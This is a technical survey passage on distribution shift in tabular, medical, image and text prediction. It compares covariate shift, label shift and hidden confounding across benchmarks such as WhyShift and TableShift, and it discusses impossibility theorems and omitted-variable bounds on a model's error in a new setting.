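Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, train a model on artificial tasks, half of which mix rows from up to four related environments. The environments can differ by covariate shift, label shift, a change in the inputs within each class, or a deliberate change to the mechanism behind an input. The rows aren't labelled by environment, so the model has to infer from the examples which relations to rely on. TAFFY had the best average rank on six collections of classification tasks and five of regression tasks. These are standard benchmark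 collections such as OpenML-CC18, where the test rows come from the same data set as the examples, so the rankings don't show whether training on shifted tasks helps in a new hospital.

Using all inputs also gives only a small advantage with these models. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular foundation models* (2026) predicts how long patients stay in hospital. On one group of patients, TabPFN explained 76.1% of the variation with all inputs and 74.5% with 21 inputs selected by a causal search. With only the three inputs that the search found by pooling several groups of patients, the figure fell to 52%.

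The same paper describes a risk of using all the data. A model that seemed good at distinguishing injured from uninjured patients was mostly detecting which measurements were missing, because the two groups came from sources with different recording practices. Each clinical input was only modestly informative on its own. A pattern of missing values can predict the outcome very well in the training data, but that pattern can disappear at a hospital that fills in its forms differently.

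## How often real shifts fit either assumption

A researcher can produce an exact covariate shift or label shift by resampling a data set, but real differences between states, hospitals and years may fit neither assumption. Checking whether they do requires labels from both settings, because a detector that uses only inputs misses a pure change in p(y|x), as experiments in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) confirm.

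### Splitting a drop in accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and label. This relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both settings.

Their method therefore uses an imaginary population, the shared distribution, which consists mostly of inputs that are common in both places:

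s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

It has five steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out source data and on labelled target data.
2. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as for importance weighting.
3. Weight each source case by the probability this classifier gives for "target", and each target case by the probability it gives for "source". With equal numbers from each setting, both samples now represent the shared distribution. Unequal numbers need a correction.
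4. Measure the model's error rate on each weighted sample.
5. Subtract one weighted error rate from the other. The inputs are now alike, so this gap is the part due to the changed relation. The rest of the drop is due to changed inputs.

Cai and colleagues split the second part again, into difficult cases that have become more common and cases that the source hardly contained.

The first column below shows the method applied to the emergency department example, where a hidden confounder changed. The second shows it applied to version B of hospital Q, which is a pure label shift. The last two rows were calculated from unrounded values.

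| | Hidden confounder | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Error in source | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Error in source, weighted to shared distribution | 22.6% | 9.8% |
| Error in target, weighted to shared distribution | 52.4% | 17.7% |
| Error in target | 57.2% | 14.0% |
| Part due to changed inputs | 8.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Part due to changed relation | 29.9 points | 7.9 points |

A label shift normally changes p(y|x), so it also shows up as a changed relation. A large figure in the last row is therefore evidence against covariate shift, but it does not rule out label shift. To test for label shift, Cai and colleagues suggest running the method with the label in place of the input. The method then compares error rates within each class, and for version B the part due to a changed relation would be zero.

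The method was tested on artificial shifts. A model that predicted employment, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 17.4 percentage points less accurate on the general population. The method correctly attributed nearly all of this loss to inputs that were rare or absent in the training data. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the method again attributed the loss to the inputs, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

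The result applies to one model and to the kinds of cases found in both settings. If the second classifier separates source cases from target cases almost perfectly, the settings have few comparable cases, and the estimated change in the relation applies to only a small part of the population.

### Census tables and traffic records

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this method in WhyShift, a benchmark built from five data sets. Three come from the US census and cover income, change of address and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. The researchers trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and reported seven shifts in detail. In the table, R² measures how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target.

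| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
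| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by resampling, because they found that, among the natural shifts, changed inputs played a large role only in those between years.

Pairing each of the first six sources with every available target gives 169 pairs. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80% and wrongly implies that all 169 pairs had drops this large.) Covariate shift is therefore a poor description of most of the harmful shifts in this collection.

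The collection is narrower than the number of pairs suggests, because 150 of the 169 pairs come from the three census tasks, each of which uses a single source state. The finding also doesn't extend to every difference between groups of people. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group by sex and race in five standard data sets and tested them on the smallest, the models did almost as well as models trained on the smallest group itself. p(y|x) seems to have been nearly the same in both groups.

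Later work by overlapping teams also found mainly changed relations. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used every US state and Puerto Rico as a source in the three census tasks, which gives 7,650 pairs. Their plotted breakdown covers only the 500 pairs per task where the changed relation did the most damage, so it can't show what a typical pair looks like. But another result suggests that the method measures something real. On the health insurance task, adjusting a model with 32 labelled target cases improved its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the largest changes in the relation.

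*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2025), a revision of the WhyShift paper, tested 45 methods on 172 source-target pairs from eight data sets. Changes in p(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

### Drops that follow the class frequencies

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, December 2023) presents a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no tasks from health, finance, education and politics. The accuracy of well-tuned tree models fell by 1.25 points on the least affected task, predicting income in another region, and by 34.5 points on the most affected, predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer an exercise correctly. On the seven health tasks, it fell by between 3.4 and 6.3 points. Gardner and colleagues included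 only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so the benchmark can't show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy.

The drops were larger where class frequencies changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest drops (school exercises, home equity loans, public health insurance and college completion) were also the four whose class frequencies changed most. The researchers found no clear relation between the drops and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift.

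A change in class frequencies doesn't show that the label shift assumption holds, because label shift also requires p(x|y) to stay the same. Covariate shift usually changes class frequencies too. In version A of hospital Q, for example, the sick share rises from 20% to 42.5% although p(y|x) never changes. The poor performance of the label shift methods in TableShift doesn't count against the assumption either. Those methods prepare a model for unknown class frequencies, whereas BBSE and expectation-maximization estimate the new frequencies from target inputs, which the benchmark doesn't let methods use.

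Gardner and colleagues also suggest, as an exploratory finding, that changed inputs may explain most of the remaining drops, because changes in a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in p(x). But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so their distribution can change only if p(x) does, whether or not p(y|x) also changes. The correlation is therefore not evidence against WhyShift.

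Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the source and in the target, much stronger than in most WhyShift settings. But they pooled all the tasks, which raises the correlation because a task that is easy in one place tends to be easy elsewhere. The WhyShift figures compare models within a single source-target pair, so they are more useful to a developer choosing between models for one new setting.

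The researchers split several tasks into source and target by a personal trait, such as race, education or poverty level. If that trait is one of the model's inputs, target cases have no exact counterparts in the source, so overlap fails. If it isn't, the trait is a hidden variable whose distribution has changed, and it may well be a confounder.

Newer models still have this problem. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested up to nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks and reported AUROC losses between 0.003 and 0.060. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a few models improved slightly.) The AUROC loss was moderate for home equity loans and larger for lead poisoning in children. In TableShift, by contrast, accuracy had fallen by 22.6 points on the loan task and 5.1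 on the lead task. This pattern would fit a change in the loan data that was mainly label shift, which can greatly reduce accuracy without affecting AUROC. But this is weak evidence, because the two studies used different models.

### Hospitals and clinics

Few medical studies test each part of the data separately for changes. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) did so for two applications in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They drew a graph of the likely causal relations between the recorded variables. For each variable, they weighted the cases so that its causes matched between source and target, then tested whether the variable still differed. They call a shift "compound" if it directly affects several variables.

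In the first application, a model identified skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and then applied to 1,843 cases from Colombia. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about one percentage point in the US and by 13 points in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues had the photographs, diagnosis, age and sex for both places. They left out medical history and symptoms because they had them only for the US.

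The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency, and among those who also had the same condition, the photographs differed. This last result contradicts label shift, even after allowing for demographics. The study does not report a direct test of covariate shift, but p(y|x) normally changes when both the class frequencies and the images within each class change.

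Part of the difference in the photographs may come from how clinics work. Among women over 65 with one type of benign skin growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. Also, clinicians mostly entered the patient's sex in the US data, while patients mostly reported it themselves in the Colombian data.

The second application predicted, from the first 24 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would stay more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units of a Boston hospital, and the target was 10,442 patients in its heart units. The records given to the model covered age, sex, previous illnesses, treatments, laboratory results and vital signs, but not the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a main driver of all the other variables.

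That description rests on clinical judgement, and their tests support it only in part. Age, sex, five of the previous illnesses and the treatments differed between the units. But among patients matched on age, sex, illnesses and treatments, length of stay did not differ significantly between the units. If the unrecorded reason for admission had a strong effect on length of stay beyond what those variables account for, this test should probably have detected it, because general and heart units admit patients for such different reasons. The treatments may indicate the reason well enough that the reason itself is not needed. The tests compare only averages, so they could have missed a real difference. Even so, this plausible example of hidden confounding is compatible with covariate shift in the recorded variables.

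More recent medical studies confirm that models lose accuracy when moved between hospitals, but mostly do not show why. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes the loss as routine even for large models trained on health records. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes a lack of research on real medical shifts and cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals.

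*When Validation Fails* (2025) comes closer to isolating a cause. It reports that a model of blood pressure trained on one hospital database predicted worse than a constant guess on 1,060 patients from another. When the model was restricted to inputs defined identically in both databases, its R² fell from −0.02 to −0.12. The paper concludes that the relations between the inputs and blood pressure did not carry over. But the typical error was smaller with the restricted inputs, at 17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7. This is possible only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in the second test, so the two R² values are not a fair comparison.

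An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore looks for subgroups in which accuracy has fallen a lot, and then for the inputs whose distribution or relation to the label has changed.

### Images and text

Liu and colleagues expect p(y|x) to change less for images and text, because people usually label them from the input alone. Zeng and colleagues say much the same about images, but neither paper measures this difference.

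Cai and colleagues studied an ordinary network that sorted satellite photographs by land use. The training images dated from before 2013, while the target images dated from 2016 or later and had a different mix of world regions. The network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on the target images. Almost none of this loss came from a change in the relation between the label and the network's internal summary of the image (−0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.40).

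They then repeated the analysis on the same photographs and labels, using a network trained to make its summaries of old and new images hard to tell apart. The part due to changed inputs fell to 1.7 points, as intended, but the part due to a changed relation rose to 5.3, so the network did hardly any better overall. Making the summaries more alike had probably removed information that the network needed to interpret the images in both periods. Whether a shift counts as a covariate shift therefore depends on both the data and what the model keeps from the input.

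*OoD-Bench* (2021) offers possible counter-evidence. It measures two kinds of change in image collections. In a diversity shift, the target contains kinds of input that the source lacked. In a correlation shift, a feature that was correlated with the label in the source no longer is. One of the two shifts dominated in most of the collections. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, and it relates correlation shift to latent shift because a hidden variable can link the feature with the label.

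A correlation shift doesn't always break the covariate shift assumption. Suppose nearly all the boats in the training photographs are on water, and many in the target are on trailers. A boat in a clear photograph is recognizable on either background, so p(y|x) stays the same, and only a model that relies on the water has a problem. But if a photograph is so blurred that the water is the best clue, the probability that the same image shows a boat is different in the target, which breaks the assumption.

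Whether the same text keeps the same label also depends on where the labels come from. Landeiro and Culotta's classifiers inferred a Twitter user's city or a politician's party from text, but nobody had determined those labels by reading it, so the same words could go with different labels as the population changed.

Even when people label only what they see, they may disagree. Schrouff and colleagues list different ways of obtaining labels among the causes of shift. Suppose that 10% of the comments on a website are borderline, and that one team of moderators calls 70% of these abusive while another calls 30% abusive. A model trained on the first team's labels classifies all borderline comments as abusive. Its accuracy will be 4 percentage points lower when the second team supplies the labels, even if the comments are the same and there is no hidden confounder.

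### Confounders, rules and measurements

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the relation between features and label changes so often in tabular data because important variables are missing. The best test is to add a variable suspected to be missing and see whether the relation becomes stable.

Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the data for a model that predicted employment in West Virginia and then in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed about three-quarters of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When they included education, accuracy in Maryland was 70%. This shows that a missing variable can produce the pattern seen in WhyShift, but not that one caused it there.

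The income model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico is a more natural case. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between the features and income differed most among college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. They suspected language, since these jobs require communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The original data set had no language variable, so they added English proficiency from the census. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference when the model was used in South Dakota.

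This is probably the best evidence that a specific unrecorded variable was involved in a real shift, but English proficiency may be mainly a marker for living in a poorer economy. Only about 11% of the people in the Puerto Rican data earn over $50,000, compared with 41% in California. In California, people who speak little English tend to earn less, so adding English proficiency would lead the model to predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans. Anything that lowered its predictions would have helped, since a model that predicted a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would be 89% accurate, compared with about 80% for the improved model.

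In other cases, a changed rule is a more likely cause than a confounder. Louisiana opened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults in 2016, but Nebraska didn't do so until 2020. Between those dates, a person could qualify in Louisiana when someone with an identical census record in Nebraska could not. This may explain some of the 16.5-point drop between Nebraska and Louisiana.

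A change in how data are measured can look like a change in the population. *CardioMeta* (2026) reports a large loss of accuracy when a model for diabetes, hypertension and heart disease moved from a national health survey to hospital records. The hospital patients were older and sicker, but the labels had also changed, from standardized measurements in the survey to what staff had documented in the hospital. The measurements by Reddy and colleagues can't separate such causes either, because they show how much each distribution changed but not why.

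The distinction affects which correction can work. If the mix of patients or workers has changed, the source still contains some people like those in the target, and a method that identifies them can give them more weight. Medicaid's rules could also count as a hidden variable, but overlap fails for that variable because nobody in the Nebraska data lived under Louisiana's rules. Reweighting the Nebraska data therefore cannot show who is insured in Louisiana.

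## What can be learned about a shift without new labels

The comparisons in the previous section needed labels from both settings, but a team moving its model to hospital Q usually has only unlabeled records from Q. Those records can sometimes rule out label shift, but never covariate shift.

### What the records can refute

Suppose overlap holds, so every kind of record found at Q also occurs at P. Whatever the distribution q(x) turns out to be, the formula

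q(x,y) = q(x) p(y|x)

describes a possible population at Q. It matches the observed records exactly, and it is a covariate shift by construction. So no set of unlabelled records can contradict covariate shift.

Label shift is more restrictive. It requires

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y),

which means that the records at Q must be a mixture of the sick and healthy records the team already knows from P. With two classes, the only free number is the prevalence. If the input has two possible values, one number also describes its whole distribution, and the team can often find a prevalence that fits. If the input has three values, two numbers describe its distribution, and a single prevalence will seldom fit both.

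The emergency department example shows the difference. Its hidden confounder was whether a patient has a regular doctor. When the record showed only whether a patient had visited, the data fitted a label shift with 90% of patients sick, although the true figure was 36%. A more detailed record could also distinguish one visit from several. In this version of the example, 15% of patients with a regular doctor had one visit and 5% had several, compared with 20% and 40% of the others. The risks still depend only on whether there was any visit.

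| Record | Sick patients at P | Healthy patients at P | Label shift with 90% sick | Observed at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | 39.0% | 87.4% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| One visit | 42.6% | 7.1% | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Several visits | 18.4% | 5.4% | 17.1% | 36.5% |

Any mixture of sick and healthy patients from P would put between 5.4% and 18.4% of patients in the last row. The observed figure at Q is 36.5%, so this is not a label shift. With 1,000 records from Q, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

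An extreme violation of label shift can also be detected from a two-valued record. At P, 61% of the sick and 12.6% of the healthy had a visit, so a share of visitors above 61% or below 12.6% at Q would have ruled out label shift. The actual share at Q, 56%, is within that range. Adding a third value doesn't always help. If a quarter of all visitors had come more than once, regardless of their health and whether they had a regular doctor, a record that separated single from repeat visits would still have fitted a 90% prevalence perfectly.

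For a long record, the team can run the same check on a classifier's scores, sorted into, say, ten bins. If label shift holds for the records, it also holds for anything computed from them, so a violation in the binned scores means label shift fails for the records too, although binning can hide some violations.

Rejecting label shift does not support covariate shift. With the three-valued record, covariate shift implies that 37% of Q's patients are sick. This is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because covariate shift also implies a 12% risk for patients without a visit, whose true risk is 43%.

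### Two impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions let a learner succeed with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Success means that, with high probability, the learner's target error comes close to that of the best classifier in a fixed family. They considered three assumptions:

- The inputs have similar distributions in both settings, as measured on the regions where two classifiers from the family can disagree.
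- Some classifier in the family has a low error in both settings at once.
- Covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that a classifier can be adapted to a new setting without new labels if the inputs are distributed similarly in the old and new settings and some classifier in the class being considered has low error in both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is enough when combined only with covariate shift, the assumption that the probability of each label given the input is the same in both settings.

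The proof for the case where inputs are similarly distributed and covariate shift holds uses a very fine grid of points between 0 and 1. Source inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points and all have the label 0. Target inputs fall only on the even-numbered points. The grid is so fine that any interval contains nearly the same share of the source inputs and the target inputs. Suppose the even-numbered points all have the label 1 in one possible target and 0 in another. Covariate shift holds for both targets, because no point occurs in both the source and the target. The data available to the learner are the same either way, and any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

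A second construction shows that importance weighting can help or harm. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. Target inputs all lie above 0.9. The available classifiers predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the source but predicts 0 for every target input. Weighted training uses only the source examples above 0.9 and predicts 1 for every target input. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. Target labels of 0 violate the covariate shift assumption here, because source inputs above 0.9 are labelled 1, but separating the source and target inputs into odd and even points removes the conflict.

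Both constructions violate overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source would change nothing important. They are right for any fixed amount of data. If the even points made up 0.1% of the source, 1,000 source examples would include one of them on average, and the effective sample size from the section on importance weighting would also be about one. More data would eventually reveal the labels. So with overlap, the theorem means that no single sample size is enough for every problem, though a particular problem may still be easy.

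They also point out that when records are so long that the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input hardly ever appears in both samples. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so even labelled target data can't contradict it unless one also assumes that similar inputs have similar risks.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs.

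A more modest goal is to leave the model alone and just estimate how accurate it will be. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this is no easier in general. If nothing restricts the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable exactly when q(y|x) is. One direction is obvious. For the other, suppose two versions of the target, q₁ and q₂, fit the same unlabelled data but differ in the probability of label 1 for some inputs. Take the classifier that predicts 0 wherever q₁ gives label 1 the higher probability, and 1 wherever q₂ does. Its error under q₁ exceeds its error under q₂ by

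Σₓ q(x) |q₁(1|x) − q₂(1|x)|,

which is above zero, and the unlabelled data cannot show which error is the real one. The three versions of hospital Q in the first section illustrate this. A model that predicts disease after a positive test is 87.5% accurate in version A, 86% in version B and 12.5% in version C, and all three have the same records.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. If the model is 81% accurate in the source, 81% of source cases lie above the threshold. The share of target cases above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the two-valued emergency department example, it would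 predict 56% accuracy at Q, with ties broken at random. Importance weighting predicts 72%, and the actual accuracy is 43%. The method did well on the benchmarks because confidence and accuracy happened to fall together there, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

### Letting both factors change, within limits

If covariate shift and label shift are both too strict, a team can look for a looser assumption that still gives an answer. Factorizable joint shift, mentioned in the first section, requires only that

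r(x,y) = a(x) b(y)

for some functions a and b. Tasche worked out exactly how much the unlabelled data leave open when there are two classes. Provided that the record carries some information about the disease and never settles it completely, every target prevalence between 0 and 100% comes with exactly one factorizable shift that fits the records. The correction then multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same number. These are three of the possibilities for hospital Q:

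| Share sick at Q | Odds multiplied by | Risk after positive test | Risk after negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% (covariate shift) | 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 60% (label shift) | 6 | 96% | 24% |

So a team that knows the prevalence from another source, such as a national survey, can calculate the rest. But multiplying every patient's odds by the same number doesn't change how the patients rank. In every row, the odds after a positive test are 76 times the odds after a negative one, as they are at P.

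A latent shift that changes the ratio between patients' odds is therefore not factorizable, and the shift in the emergency department example changes this ratio. Even if the team knew Q's true prevalence, the correction would give risks of 57% with a visit and 11% without, but the true risks are 31% and 43%.

Under sparse joint shift, the label and a few features can change together, while the remaining features keep the same distribution given those few and the label. This is much like the generalized label shift described earlier, but in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) do not require the team to know in advance which features shift. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but a departing customer in a given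 state looks much as before.

Write x_I for the features that shift. The joint ratio then depends only on x_I and y, and Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, derived the matching correction:

q(y|x) ∝ [q(y|x_I) / p(y|x_I)] · p(y|x).

This is the label shift formula applied separately for each value of x_I. Suppose that in the source, 40% of both young and old people who take a COVID-19 test are positive, and that in the target, 50% of the young and 80% of the old are. Someone with a source probability of 50% then has a target probability of 60% if young and 86% if old.

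If the team knows that age is the feature that shifts, it can solve an ordinary label shift problem within each age group. Finding the shifted feature from unlabelled data is harder. Chen and colleagues proved that the data are enough to identify the shifted features if, for any two candidate sets, the features outside both sets still distinguish the classes (the class distributions over those features must be linearly independent). This can't hold if more than half of the features may shift, because two candidate sets could then include every feature.

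Their method, SEES, searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. They tested it on the COVID-19 shift just described, created by resampling real test records. SEES correctly identified age as the relevant feature, even though the share of old people was the same in source and target. A team looking for features whose distributions had changed would have missed age, because most of the other features had changed instead. The model's accuracy differed between the two settings by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated the difference at 16.7 points, BBSE at 26.3, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, at 1.6.

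They also tested it on real differences between US states and between years. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, of the estimated change in accuracy:

| Task | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Public health insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues write that SEES consistently beats both rivals, but its discrete version did slightly worse than BBSE on the health insurance data. The results are still decent evidence that real shifts are often closer to sparse than to either standard assumption. Tasche found inconsistencies in the estimation algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, so a corrected version might do better.

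Tasche also showed that if the assumption holds for a set of features, it still holds when more features are added to that set. Adding features to be safe is therefore harmless in principle, but it leaves fewer features outside the set to identify the shift with.

A latent shift is sparse only if, given the label and a few recorded features, the rest of the record adds no information about U. In the customer example, the state meets this condition because the company records it. If the company didn't record it, the state might still be weakly related to dozens of features (income, phone model, time of calls), and the joint ratio would depend on all of them. A person's access to a doctor probably affects most of a medical record in the same way.

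### Testing for a confounder across environments

A team with labelled data from many hospitals can look for hidden confounding before it has data from a new hospital. Suppose the emergency department example holds at four hospitals that differ only in how many patients lack a regular doctor.

| No regular doctor | Patients with a visit | Risk after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 60% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
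| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 56% | 31% |

The team can't see the first column, but it can see that hospitals with more visits have a lower risk after a visit. If visits influenced disease and nothing hidden influenced both, there would be no reason for p(x) and p(y|x) to change together across hospitals. Karlsson and Krijthe's *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) presents a test for hidden confounding that uses data from multiple environments. CoCo, a 2024 method, looks for variables whose mechanisms tend to change in the same environments.

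The dependence also appears in pairs of patients. We can choose one of the two extreme hospitals at random and draw two patients from it. If the first had a visit, that patient's risk of disease is 36% when the second also had one and 44% when the second did not. The risks differ because the second patient's record is evidence about which hospital both are in, and so about whether the first has a regular doctor.

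All this assumes that the mechanisms vary independently when there is no confounder. If richer regions have both fewer visits and better treatment, the two will be correlated across regions even when every patient's confounders are recorded. A confounder whose distribution is the same everywhere would go unnoticed.

The direction of causation matters even more here. Under pure label shift, as between hospital P and version B of hospital Q, p(x) and p(y|x) change together even without a confounder. A team that assumed x causes y would wrongly report a hidden confounder.

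Such tests also need many environments. With four hospitals, even a perfect ordering in either direction, like the one in the table, would arise by chance one time in twelve. With five, it would arise one time in sixty.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

When no assumption determines the target error, a team can estimate how large it could be if the omitted variables had a given strength. Economists have long done this for causal effects. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from linear models to flexible ones, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) adapted it to language models' error in a new setting.

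They start from the fact that a model works with a numerical representation φ of a text, which drops some of what the text contains. It also knows nothing about outside variables z, such as who wrote the text. Lin and colleagues assume that covariate shift and overlap would hold given the full text and z. Let ℓ be the loss on one example, and define a "short" and a "long" version of two quantities:

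- The expected loss is g_s = E_p[ℓ|φ] in the short version and g = E_p[ℓ|x,z] in the long one.
- The importance weight is w_s = q(φ)/p(φ) in the short version and w = q(x,z)/p(x,z) in the long one.

The team can estimate only the short versions. The usual "doubly robust" estimate of the target loss combines them:

L_s = E_p[w_s(ℓ − g_s)] + E_q[g_s].

Its name comes from the fact that, if nothing relevant is missing, it is right as long as either the weights or the predicted losses are right. If something is missing, the true target loss L differs from it by

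L − L_s = E_p[(g − g_s)(w − w_s)].

To check this, multiply out the right-hand side and use the fact that g_s and w_s are the averages of g and w among source examples with the same φ. Three of the four terms then equal L_s up to sign, and the fourth is L. In words, an omitted variable does damage only if it predicts both where the model makes mistakes and what has become more common. Writing the average product as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

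|L − L_s| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The data determine the last two factors. σ² = E_p[(ℓ − g_s)²] measures how badly the representation predicts the loss, and ν² = E_p[w_s²] is the quantity that governed the variance of importance weighting. The other three are the sensitivity parameters, which someone has to assume:

- **C_Y²** is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables explain. It cannot exceed 1.
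- **C_D²** is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight once the weights take the omitted variables into account. It has no upper limit.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the two errors, g − g_s and w − w_s.

The worst case is then L_s + ρC_YC_Dσν, with the largest values the team considers plausible. (Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation and print the true loss in place of L_s in this formula. Both seem to be slips, and Chernozhukov and colleagues use the plain correlation.)

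Omitting a variable may cause no bias even when it strongly predicts both the treatment and the outcome. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the treatment equals U² and the outcome depends on the treatment and on U, where U follows a bell curve centred on zero. U explains all of the remaining variation in both, but U and U² are uncorrelated, so ρ = 0 and omitting U causes no bias.

In the emergency department example, with the original two-valued record, ρ is 1. Importance weighting estimates an error rate of 27.7% at Q. The omitted variable has C_Y = 0.31 and C_D = 2.05, and σν, computed from the data, is 0.465, so the formula adds 29.5 percentage points and gives the true error of 57.2%. To obtain this figure, a team would have to assume ρC_YC_D = 0.63. Because C_D has no upper bound, the team has to choose a value for this product however much unlabelled data it has, as the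 impossibility results would suggest.

Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the three parameters by benchmarking. The team trains a second model on a richer representation, treats it as the long version, and calculates the parameters from the difference between the two models. If no richer representation exists, the team can delete features from the one it has and measure how much they mattered. This is sensible, but it assumes that unrecorded factors matter no more than the recorded ones.

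Their first experiment tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on competition mathematics. The source was the MATH problem set, and the targets were two altered versions of it, one with superficial changes such as new numbers and a harder one with changes to the underlying logic. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, especially the harder one. The researchers then raised ρC_YC_D until the worst case matched the model's actual performance, which took much larger values for the harder version. Of the representations they compared, GPT-4.1's own required the smallest values, and most of the others hardly reflected the change in the problems.

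One of the word-count representations gave a negative estimate of ν². Because ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative, the result for that representation means little. Lack of overlap is a more general concern, since the altered problems do not occur in MATH. The long weights are therefore not strictly finite, and the formula's guarantee does not apply as stated.

The other experiments trained models to minimize the worst case instead of the ordinary estimate. Lin and colleagues used product reviews with an artificial label built from ten known features, and hid a random selection of those features in each of 100 runs. The advantage of worst-case training over doubly robust training grew with the true strength of the hidden features.

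They then tried 11 values of ρC_YC_D on each of two real data sets. The first task was to predict how positive readers found a sentence, with training sentences whose writers meant to be positive and test sentences whose writers did not. The gain was largest when ρC_YC_D was near 0.8. The second task was to detect hate speech on the site Gab after training on Reddit, and the gain was largest near 0.06. Above those values, more pessimism made the models worse.

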